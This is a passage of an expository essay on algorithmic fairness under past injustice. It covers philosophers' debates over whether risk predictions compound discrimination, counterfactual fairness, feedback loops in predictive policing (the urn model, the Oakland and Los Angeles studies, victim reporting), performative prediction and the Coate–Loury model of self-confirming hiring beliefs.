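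Switching to other features may not help. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because racial discrimination has lowered some applicants' pay, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay can damage a person's credit and chances of marriage, and the stress of discrimination can damage health, so the new features may be effects of the same wrong.

It is harder to explain why the cause of a disadvantage should matter. Hellman describes Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose father and brother are in prison. Data suggest that crime in the family predicts reoffending, and a parole board has to decide whether to count it against him. If counting it seems troubling, there may be a reason not to compound misfortune as well as injustice. Hellman leaves this open because she is more confident about the reason not to compound injustice.

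Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains these intuitions better than Hellman's duty does. The two duties differ if, for example, the lender refuses an unemployed man from the Flats because of a fraud conviction that has nothing to do with the town's employers. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty counts against the refusal because the man is already unjustly worse off, but Hellman's does not, since the conviction is not an effect of the injustice.

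Eidelson discusses a broader concern, which he calls prioritarian regard, for anyone who is badly off through no fault of their own. It would cover Brett and could also cover the 200 people on the Hill without steady work.

### Whether the decision carries the wrong forward

Eidelson mainly objects to the second premise. He agrees that the insurer's policy is troubling, but thinks this is because of what it expresses. An insurer that treats abuse as just another variable may seem to accept the abuse. He then imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release. One prisoner was abused as a child, which affected his personality in a way that raises his risk of violence, and the state keeps him in prison because of his result. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson denies that the state is using the abuse against the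 prisoner. He thinks the state owes the prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

The town's lender is in the same position as this state, because steady work would predict repayment even if employers were fair. The same is true of many features in risk tools. Eidelson expects that, even without any earlier injustice, criminal history would predict reoffending and employment history would predict job performance. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* reaches a related conclusion about tools such as COMPAS. It distinguishes several versions of the duty not to compound injustice and argues that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely conflict with some of them.

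Eidelson also describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice, but loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about black candidates. The decision doesn't compound any earlier injustice against her, but it seems as objectionable as the others.

Hellman argues that employers and lenders choose their own criteria and know that unjust conditions affect who meets them, so they bear some responsibility for the result. In her reply to Eidelson, she suggests that his intuitions and hers may differ. His objection makes it doubtful that the lender shares in the employers' wrongdoing, but it does not remove the harm, since 400 people whom discrimination kept out of work also go without a loan. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty depends only on that harm, so the argument can hold without the claim of complicity.

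Eidelson's own explanation is that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible identity such as race, because it encourages stereotypes, concentrates poverty in isolated neighbourhoods and makes other people less sympathetic to those who suffer. Accurate selection preserves this pattern, which is a reason to change the selection however the pattern arose. This explanation covers cases that Hellman's does not, such as a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes many women although no injustice made women shorter than men.

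Eidelson's account has difficulty explaining why a rejected applicant might feel personally wronged. On his view, the law should protect her because helping her would lessen a pattern of disadvantage. Someone equally badly off whose disadvantage is not part of such a pattern would have no similar claim.

### When ignoring risk harms the same group

Even if the first two premises are true, a decision maker may have stronger reasons to act on the prediction. If the lender approved all 600 people in the Flats without steady work, 150 of them would default. Eidelson points out that borrowers who lose a home or go bankrupt can end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. Relaxing the criteria could then harm the group it was meant to help.

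In criminal justice, equalizing detention rates can harm third parties. Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants from the Flats. If released, 200 of them would each have a 40 percent chance of committing a serious assault, and the other 800 would each have a 5 percent chance. These estimates are accurate, and the higher risk results from poverty that the town's employers caused. The court would normally detain the 200, but it detains only 50 so that the detention rate matches the Hill's. Of the 150 additional people it releases, 60 commit a serious assault and 90 do not.

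Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, shares Corbett-Davies and Goel's concern that the harm from such releases falls largely on the defendants' own communities. Most of the 60 victims would probably live in the Flats and have suffered from the same exclusion as the defendants. Hellman's principle against compounding injustice protects the defendants but not the victims, because the court does not take the victims' disadvantage as a reason for releasing anyone. A duty not to harm people who are already unjustly worse off would apply to both groups, so the court would have to weigh 60 assaults against the detention of 150 people, 90 of them needlessly.

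Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh the principle. She does not think someone has to stay with an abusive partner whose violence results from childhood abuse. In hiring and lending, she allows that the principle may matter only for applicants who fall just short.

Competition also limits what a single firm can do. An insurer that charges abused women the normal rate has to charge everyone slightly more, and may lose customers to rivals that charge these women more. Hellman therefore sees a case for legislation, and cites a 2015 article that counted 42 American states with laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

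### Judging a model against a world without the unjust path

Some researchers have tried to turn the idea of undoing past injustice into mathematics. They start with a diagram of what causes what. In the town, it looks like this:

```
District ───┐
            ├───> Steady work ───> Default
Skill ──────┘
```

The arrow from district to steady work represents discrimination by employers. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), require a prediction to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Let A be the group, X the recorded features, Ŷ the prediction, and U the background causes that group does not affect, which here means skill. For every prediction y and any two groups a and b, the definition requires

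P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←b means that we change the person's group to b in the causal model, keep U fixed, and recalculate everything the group affects. A woman from the Flats with a trade score of 40 has no steady work, so the lender predicts a 25 percent chance of default. If she had come from the Hill, she would have had steady work and the lender would have predicted 5 percent. The model violates the definition even though it never uses her district.

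A prediction that uses only skill satisfies the definition, because district does not affect skill in the diagram. But the lender can make such a prediction in more than one way.

Suppose the lender trains a model on the recorded defaults, with the trade score as the only feature. Among people who scored between 21 and 60, those from the Hill default 5 percent of the time and those from the Flats 25 percent, so the model predicts 15 percent for all of them. The lender refuses them all and approves 40 percent of each district. Nobody from the Flats gains, and 400 low-risk people from the Hill lose their loans.

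Alternatively, the lender could predict how often people would default if employers applied the Hill's standard to everyone. It would then predict a 5 percent default rate for anyone scoring above 20 and approve 80 percent of each district. But 400 of the 800 people it approved in the Flats would still have no steady work. Of the 800, 120 would default, or 15 percent instead of the predicted 5.

The second model is closer to what Jones and Glocker recommend. An expert marks each causal path as fair or unfair, and the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without the unfair paths. They treat fairness as a distribution shift in which the new distribution may be hypothetical. But the lender has to collect its debts in the actual town. The employers can make better use of such a model, because they could remove the unfair path themselves by hiring on trade score alone.

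Path-based methods allow some effects of group membership. If people from the Flats were younger on average and young people defaulted more often, the lender might regard the effect through age as fair and remove only the effect through employment. Kusner and colleagues' definition, applied to the whole diagram, would rule out both effects.

### Race is not a switch

In the diagram, changing someone's district affects only the hiring standard, but changing their race is much harder to define. The philosopher Lily Hu objects to audits that imagine a different race while everything else stays the same, because race affects schooling, neighbourhood, wealth and much else. Jessica discusses this objection in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a post on a statistics blog, and quotes Hu's example of Jamal, a black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black high school.

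A researcher testing whether an employer treated Jamal fairly might compare him with Greg, his white counterpart. Greg could attend the same school and have the same 3.7 GPA. He could have a 3.9 there, to allow for the gap in grades between the school's black and white students. Or he could have a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby. Each is a reasonable way to decide how Jamal's other characteristics would change with his race, but an employer might call back one version of Greg and not another, and the data do not determine which comparison is right.

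This is a serious problem for any claim to have found the one correct counterfactual, but it is less serious for a question about a specific wrong. Researchers can ask how many people from the Flats would have had jobs if employers had used a single standard, without saying what it would mean for a person to belong to another group. Hellman similarly says that injustice causes women's lower incomes, and denies claiming that being female does. Even the narrower question requires assumptions, including how far back to begin, because with fair employers, parents in the Flats would have earned more and their children might have had different schooling.

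### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson, who compares prediction to a mirror, argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. A forecast relies on past patterns continuing, so in an unequal society it will project the inequality into the future.

Changing the algorithm cannot solve this. The lender's calibrated scores, for example, must average 9 percent on the Hill and 17 percent in the Flats, whatever method or features it uses. If the lender closes the gap between these averages by excluding features or adjusting the scores, the scores will be wrong on average in at least one district.

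Mayson distinguishes accurate records of an unjust world from distorted data, such as arrest records when police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. She thinks officials should stop predicting a distorted outcome and, if they have no reliable data on the outcome that matters, accept that they cannot predict it. When the data represent serious crime fairly, she recommends leaving the measurement alone and changing how the system responds to risk.

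Who counts as dangerous also depends on which events officials choose to record and predict. Mayson cites studies in which white and Hispanic college students used illegal drugs more than black and Asian students did. She also notes that senior employees of financial firms, who are disproportionately white men, commit a disproportionate share of major financial crimes. A court that predicted those offences would consider different people dangerous.

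Hellman is slightly more hopeful about algorithms. A model might find features that predict repayment as well as income does but depend less on past discrimination. Developers would have to search for them deliberately, by training the model to reduce the gap between groups as well as to predict repayment. A sharp fall in accuracy would then be evidence that the original model relied heavily on the effects of injustice. The averages would still differ, but new features could help the lender find some of the 450 people in the Flats who would repay despite having no steady work.

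### Fairness ideals in a non-ideal world

Political philosophers distinguish between ideal theory, which starts by describing a perfectly just society, and non-ideal theory, which starts from actual injustices and their causes. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on fair algorithms is small-scale ideal theory. Researchers imagine a fair allocation, define a metric for how far a model departs from it, and change the model to reduce that distance.

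The ideal may leave out important wrongs. Most fairness metrics compare groups, so a judge who refuses parole to everyone satisfies them. The prisoners could still complain that the judge ignored the facts of their cases, which is an injustice however other people are treated.

Reducing the distance can also be the wrong remedy. The lender's approval rates differ by 40 percentage points. The lender could eliminate the difference by refusing 400 Hill applicants with steady work or by approving 400 Flats applicants without it. The metric would be the same either way, and it would not show that the difference comes from a hiring rule. Fazelpour and Lipton mention a similar mistake in arguments against affirmative action that conclude we should ignore race now because an ideal society would. Doing so could leave existing disadvantages in place.

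Finally, ideal theories often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so they give little guidance on how much the lender should sacrifice when the employers refuse to change.

Metrics are still useful. A 40-point difference in approvals is a good reason to investigate, and Fazelpour and Lipton allow ideals a role as hypotheses about what might solve a problem, which people can revise if they fail. But knowing the cause does not settle what the lender should do about tomorrow's applicants. The employers may take years to reform, and until then the lender must choose between refusing victims of discrimination and making loans it expects to lose money on.

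### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) question whether institutions should make such decisions by prediction at all. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them on that basis. The definition covers pre-trial risk tools such as COMPAS, but not software that applies a hand-written welfare rule or a model that imitates human graders' essay marks.

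They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications, and found at least partial evidence that seven objections applied to each. The objections are that:

- good predictions may not lead to good decisions;
- the recorded target may differ from what people care about;
- the training data rarely match the cases on which the model is used;
- social outcomes are hard to predict accurately;
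- changes to the algorithm cannot fix differences in performance between groups;
- giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving;
- people change their behaviour to get better scores.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is illegitimate unless its developers can justify it. They say that civil society currently has to show that a system is harmful, and that developers should instead have to show that it is not.

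Several of these objections concern inaccurate predictions, so they do not apply to the lender with sound records, but others do. The lender cannot tell from a 25 percent chance of default whether a smaller loan or a later first payment would help. An applicant in the Flats also has little to contest, because it is true that she has no steady work.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a fictional state that abolishes its minimum driving age of 16. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and a risk evaluation by a model that predicts accidents. Neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, so the system disadvantages people by race and class. If legislators had written the rule themselves, someone would have had to propose making it easier for richer teenagers to get a licence, and defend this in public. When the only aim is accuracy, such a rule can emerge without anyone proposing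 it. This is a good objection to the system even if its predictions are correct.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives are also flawed, since human judgement can be inconsistent, costly and biased, and hand-written rules are often crude and seldom tested. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, keeps many careful 15-year-olds off the road. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is strongest where an error can put someone in jail, and weaker where little is at stake and the prediction replaces an equally arbitrary rule.

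### Human judgement and a different use of scores

Mayson makes a more general reply to people who would reject algorithms. A judge's expectations also come from the past, through memory and anecdote instead of data, so they reflect the same inequality, though less visibly. If a judge's estimates for the Hill and the Flats are right on average, they will differ by as much as the model's do. If they are wrong, the difference could be larger or smaller, and the court will struggle to tell which. Returning the decision to judges therefore does not remove the inequality. But this reply does not show that a court should act on either kind of forecast, and it does not answer Hellman's concern that prediction will spread to many more decisions because algorithms make it easy.

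Mayson proposes responding to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. The lender's model identifies 600 people in the Flats and 200 on the Hill as high risk. If a high score led to an offer of help with finding work, three-quarters of the offers would go to people in the Flats, and half of all offers would go to people whom employers had unfairly turned away. The difference in scores that used to lead the lender to deny loans would direct help to the district that suffered the discrimination. Hellman's argument would not count against offering this help, because doing so would leave nobody worse off.

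This works only if the help is effective, and the records cannot show that it is. People with steady work default less often, but this may be partly because careful people are better at both keeping jobs and repaying loans. If jobs account for the whole difference, finding work for the 400 people whom employers unfairly turned away would reduce their expected defaults from 100 to 20, but if carefulness accounts for all of it, the number would stay at 100. Courts face a further difficulty when a defendant poses an immediate danger, because the judge has to deal with the risk that day and support may take months to reduce it.

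## Feedback between predictions and the data they learn from

A feedback loop occurs when decisions based on a model change the data that developers next use to train or evaluate it. This happens because most institutions keep collecting records while they use a model, and its predictions affect which records they collect and sometimes how people behave. The lender had no such loop, because its files stayed the same whatever it decided about new loans.

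Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the department sends its only patrol to the district with more records, where the patrol finds one crime and records it. After 100 days the first district has 111 records and the second still has 10. Every new record is true, and an analyst who checks the forecasts will find them right each day, since the next recorded crime always came from the district with more records. The patrol never went to the second district, where it would have found just as much crime.

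This is the selective labels problem again, except that the department's choice of where to look today also helps determine where it looks tomorrow. A judge who jails a defendant hides only that defendant's outcome.

### An urn with two colours

In that example, a single extra record sends every patrol to the same place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a milder rule, under which an officer visits each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. They represent the records as an urn with a red ball for each incident in district A and a black ball for each incident in district B. Each day has three steps:

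1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. The chance of finding one is λ_A in district A and λ_B in district B.

The researchers want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so two districts with equal crime rates should each get half the patrols. In the urn model, the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share from 0 to 100 percent. One that starts with 11 red and 10 black balls will settle between about 32 and 73 percent in 95 percent of cases. More patrols do not correct the error, because the early finds determine where officers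 look later. If the officer chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would converge on the equal rates.

When the crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the right division of patrols is about 48 to 52. Once the urn reaches that division, new records arrive in the ratio 48 × 10 to 52 × 11, or about 46 to 54. The second district's share of new records is always higher than its current share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising.

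The theorem describes a limit that can take a very long time to approach. If both districts start with the same large number of records, the first district's share falls to 10 percent only after the second district's records have grown by a factor of about 31 billion, which no police department will see. The process is faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also faster when old records expire, because new records then keep their influence. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. The busier of two regions had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day against 2.82 in the other, so it should have received 57 percent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100 percent.

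### Reports from the public

Police also record crimes that residents report, and those reports arrive wherever the patrol is. Suppose district B has twice as much crime as district A and should get two-thirds of the patrols. Residents report crime in proportion to the true rates, and reported and discovered crimes count equally. If A's share of patrols is x, its new records are proportional to x + 1, where x comes from discoveries and 1 from reports. B's are proportional to 2(1 − x) + 2. The shares settle when A's share of new records equals x:

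x = (x + 1) / (5 − x)

The solution is 0.27, so B ends up with 73 percent of patrols instead of 67. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, B would get 53.6 percent instead of 52.4. Accurate public reports therefore prevent a runaway loop, though the predictions still exaggerate the difference between the districts to a limited extent. Ensign and colleagues are less reassured, because the exaggeration is small mainly when the districts are similar, and a department has little use for predictions in that case.

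Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If police spend 90 percent of their time in A and 10 percent in B, the department drops 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. If A and B have equal crime, the records it keeps are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B, which are equal. This has the same effect as importance weighting. In simulations, the corrected urns converged to the true crime rates.

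The method needs at least occasional patrols in every district. In the 100-day example, the department would discard every record from the first district and would have none from the second. The method also assumes that officers find crime at a rate that matches the true rate. If officers search twice as many people per hour in one district as in another, the correction leaves that difference in the data.

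### The Oakland simulation

The urn leaves out most of what commercial software does. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a real algorithm in *To predict and serve?* (2016). It came from PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software, which had published its method. The method adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and predicts the rate of crime in each from the times of past recorded crimes, t_i:

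rate(t) = m + Σ a·w·exp(−w(t − t_i))

Here m is the square's background rate, a is the number of further crimes each crime is expected to trigger, and w is how fast that effect fades. The formula uses no information about individuals.

To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population built to match Oakland's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Residents of those neighbourhoods were mostly non-white and had low incomes.

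The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Police following its predictions would have targeted black people at about twice the rate for white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. This result involves no feedback. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, as any model trained on them would.

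The feedback test added 20 percent more crimes to the next day's data wherever the algorithm sent police, on the assumption that police would record that many more there. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, compared with a run without the extra crimes. The extra records can never exceed a fifth of the original ones, so this loop is weaker than the urn's. The simulation cannot confirm that police would actually record 20 percent more crimes.

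PredPol replied that it did not use arrests or predict drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum's response for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains that the Oakland file included reported drug incidents as well as arrests. It also says that the researchers chose drug crime because an independent survey existed, and argues that the conclusion holds for any unrepresentative police data. The American newsroom The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not examine predictions PredPol had supplied to a police force. The simulation is therefore good evidence of what the algorithm does with skewed drug records, but much weaker evidence of what it did in cities that gave it burglary reports.

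### The Los Angeles field trial

A field trial in Los Angeles used the predictive policing algorithm on reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, and commanders encouraged them to patrol the boxes when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which.

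In the three divisions as a whole, black people made up 41 percent of the black, Latino and white people arrested, whichever map officers had. The table gives arrests inside the boxes. North Hollywood had fewer days with the algorithm's map, so the researchers scaled up its arrest numbers for those days.

| Division | Source of map | Black | Latino | White | Arrests per 100 crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
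| Foothill | Analyst | 2 | 23 | 8 | 14.9 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 9 | 37 | 15 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 9 | 19 | 6 | 7.0 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15 | 31 | 11 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 71 | 25 | 6 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 158 | 44 | 6 | 10.7 |

Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled under the algorithm, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more of it. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill. The racial make-up of the arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map (p = 0.40).

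The trial is evidence against the worry that officers will arrest a very different mix of people with an algorithm's map than with an analyst's map. It is only weak evidence that nothing changed inside the boxes. The black share of arrests there rose from 49 to 56 percent, but there were so few arrests that the data are consistent with either no effect or a considerable one. The figures for whole divisions are more precise, but the boxes accounted for less than 5 percent of arrests, so a change inside them would barely affect those figures.

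The trial also compared two ways of choosing hot spots, so it would find no difference if analysts and the algorithm sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both conditions. The trial could not detect a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the maps alternated at random within each division. Any extra records from a day with the algorithm's map became part of the history that both the algorithm and the analyst used the next day. To test for a loop, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for a long period and keep the districts' data separate.

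*Human in the Loop*, a dissertation by Isaac (2018), reanalysed the trial and concluded that the software had increased arrests of black people. Isaac rightly objects that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and observes that many arrests in these divisions were for offences the algorithm was not predicting, such as loitering and drug possession. But Isaac's significance test treats arrests per 100,000 residents as if they were numbers of arrests. In Foothill, this treats 2 and 9 arrests of black people as a much larger sample, so the test does not establish that the software increased arrests. Isaac also notes that Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol.

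### When patrols prevent crime

In the urn and the Oakland simulation, patrols discover crime. Police departments mainly hope that patrols will deter it, and deterrence can reverse the loop. Suppose that in the districts with 11 and 10 records, each district's residents would report one crime a day, but a patrol prevents that day's crime in the district it visits. On the first day the patrol visits the first district, and the second district's record rises to 11. After that, the patrol keeps going to whichever district has had fewer patrols, and after 100 days each district has about 60 records.

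Trials have produced different estimates of how much crime such patrols prevent. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps at an average level of patrolling and by 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, a difference that could be due to chance. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. In a Pittsburgh trial, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so patrols like these add few discovered crimes to the data a model learns from.

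*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies the feedback loops in earlier research and finds that they can preserve, strengthen or reduce a model's bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates predictive policing in Baltimore and also finds that the effect varies, with bias growing by different amounts over time and across models. The study does not model deterrence. It treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and assumes that the same share of them becomes known in every neighbourhood.

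### Victims who do not call the police

That last assumption is rarely true, which matters even to a vendor that uses no arrest data. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested what happens when victims in some districts are less likely to call the police. They based a simulation on Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 people in 19 districts whether they have been victims of crime and whether they reported it. They generated crimes, removed the unreported ones, and fitted a model similar to PredPol's to the rest. Because they used a similar model to generate the crimes, errors in the form of the fitted model could explain little of what they found.

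Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, and towards districts with high or medium crime and more reporting. For example, if victims report 20 percent of 100 crimes in one district and 50 percent of 60 crimes in another, police receive 20 reports from the first and 30 from the second, and they send the patrol to the second district even though it has less crime.

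Differences in how often victims report crime can leave a district with too many patrols or too few, depending on the city and the crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by black offenders on black victims, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other combinations of race. Victims in poor neighbourhoods do not consistently report less than those in rich ones.

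These errors can occur without a feedback loop, but policing can create one if it changes how often people report crime. Isaac cites a 1998 study by Levitt of 26 American cities, in which 10 percent more officers per head was associated with a 1.54 percent rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. If that relation is causal, more patrols would produce slightly more reports from the same amount of crime. The correction by Ensign and colleagues would not remove these extra reports, because it does not adjust reports from the public.

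People can create such a loop without software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of crime reports from each of two imaginary neighbourhoods and could look up the share of crimes that victims reported in each. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75 percent reporting rate has 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50 percent rate has 200. The captains chose correctly 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime. When they had to adjust for reporting rates, they did so only 41 percent of the time, and 37 percent of the captains never looked at the rates.

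In a version where a captain's choice of area raised that area's reporting rate in the next round, 37 percent of captains settled into repeatedly predicting too much crime in the same place. An algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, and the captains who most needed its advice overrode it.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example of hot-spot prediction, and lists feedback loops among the risks, especially for offences that police discover through stop and search. The Markup found in 2021 that vendors do not publish their raw data and that few independent studies exist, so outsiders can seldom check whether such a loop has developed.

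### Performative prediction

Police patrols can change both which crimes officers record and how many crimes people commit. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a general theory of the second effect. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the distribution it predicts.

Write θ for a model's parameters, z for a person's features and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on that person. Ordinary ERM assumes that z comes from one distribution, whichever model the institution adopts. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from making decisions with model θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the distribution it brings about:

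PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the distribution that this model produces. If developers retrain a stable model on the data it produced, they get the same model.

The two can differ, as an example with coin tosses in the paper shows. It works equally well for a bank with two kinds of applicant, x = 1 and x = −1. The bank predicts a chance of default of 0.5 + θx, and the true chance is

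0.5 + μx + εθx

Here μ is the difference between applicants that exists regardless of the prediction, and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects defaults, perhaps because the bank charges riskier applicants more interest. Let both be 0.2. Before the bank uses a model, 70 percent of the first kind of applicant default. A model trained on those records predicts 70 percent, but once the bank acts on it, 74 percent default. Retraining gives a prediction of 74 percent and a default rate of 74.8 percent. Repeated retraining converges on a stable model, for which the prediction and the default rate are both 75 percent. For the other kind of applicant, the default rate falls from 30 to 25 percent.

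The optimal model predicts an 83 percent chance of default for applicants of the first kind, of whom 77 percent then default. It is miscalibrated, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. By exaggerating the difference between applicants, it pushes their outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore make its forecasts more accurate by causing some of its customers to default.

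### When retraining converges

In the example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth, because ε is 0.2. The general theorem depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution D(θ) moves when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best model. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, states the condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

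ε < γ/β

The condition requires the model's influence on people to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. When it holds, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If it fails, retraining may never converge.

Threshold decisions break the condition because a tiny change in a score can change what happens to someone. Suppose a district has 20 crimes a week without extra patrols and 10 with them, and police send extra patrols whenever the model predicts at least 15. No prediction is stable under this rule. A prediction of 20 brings patrols, and crime falls to 10. A model retrained on that week predicts 10, so the patrols leave and crime returns to 20.

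*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises later findings. Once predictions influence the data too strongly for retraining to converge, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable, even where one must exist. But Farina and Perdomo proved that a mixture of successive models can be approximately stable whatever the form of D(θ), if developers update the models with a suitable learning rule. In the district, if a model predicted the average of all past weeks, its predictions would stay around 15. Police would send patrols in about half the weeks, and average crime would match the average prediction.

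### Accurate because it caused the outcome

A loop can also have more than one stable point. Suppose applicants with a certain profile default 10 percent of the time at the ordinary interest rate and 20 percent of the time at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted chance of default is at least 15 percent. If the model predicts 10 percent, the applicants pay the ordinary rate and 10 percent default. If it predicts 20 percent, they pay the high rate and 20 percent default. Both models are calibrated, so an auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will pass either one.

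The bank's history determines which of the two predictions it ends up with. If its first records came from a recession, or from a period when lenders overcharged this group, the higher prediction can outlast the conditions that first made it true. Retraining on fresh data is the usual remedy for an outdated tool, but here it only confirms the higher prediction.

Even judged only on prediction, a stable model can be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions, chiefly when the model's influence on the data is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In some of these cases the influence is still weak enough for retraining to converge, so repeated retraining would lead to that highest-risk model.

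Some predictions look accurate because people acted to prevent the outcome. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients probably died less often because hospitals had treated them intensively. A hospital that used the low scores to send such patients home would remove the care that had made the scores correct.

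As a remedy, van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting a person's risk under each available decision. The bank could then see that the same applicant's predicted risk is 10 percent at the ordinary rate and 20 percent at the high one, and that its own pricing accounts for the difference. To estimate both risks, it would need suitable data, which it could get, for example, by offering the ordinary rate to some high-scoring applicants at random.

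### Hiring beliefs that workers confirm

In 1993, long before the theory of performative prediction, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed how such a loop can sustain a difference between two groups that start out alike. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only the result of an imperfect test of whether a worker is qualified.

In an example with invented numbers, two groups each have 1,000 workers. A job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in both groups. Trained workers clearly pass the test 40 percent of the time, untrained workers clearly fail it 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. Employers hire everyone who clearly passes, and hire people with unclear results only if at least 75 percent of them are trained.

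Employers believe that 80 percent of the first group are trained. If so, by Bayes' rule, 92 percent of the group's unclear results come from trained workers, so employers hire everyone in the group with an unclear result. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of a job from 20 to 100 percent, which is worth $8,000. The 800 workers whose training costs less than that pay for it, which makes the employers' belief correct.

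Employers believe that only 40 percent of the second group are trained. In that case 67 percent of the group's unclear results come from trained workers, so employers reject its members with unclear results. Training raises a worker's chance of a job from 0 to 40 percent, which is worth $4,000. At that value 400 workers pay for training, so the employers' belief is again correct.

| | First group | Second group |
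|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief about the share trained | 80% | 40% |
| Unclear results from trained workers | 480 of 520 | 240 of 360 |
| Employers hire on an unclear result | Yes | No |
| Value of training to a worker | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Workers who train | 800 | 400 |

A model trained on accurate records of who was qualified would reproduce both beliefs and pass every calibration check. The groups do differ in training, but only because employers treat them differently. 240 trained workers in the second group miss out on a job that they would have got with the same test result if they had been in the first group.

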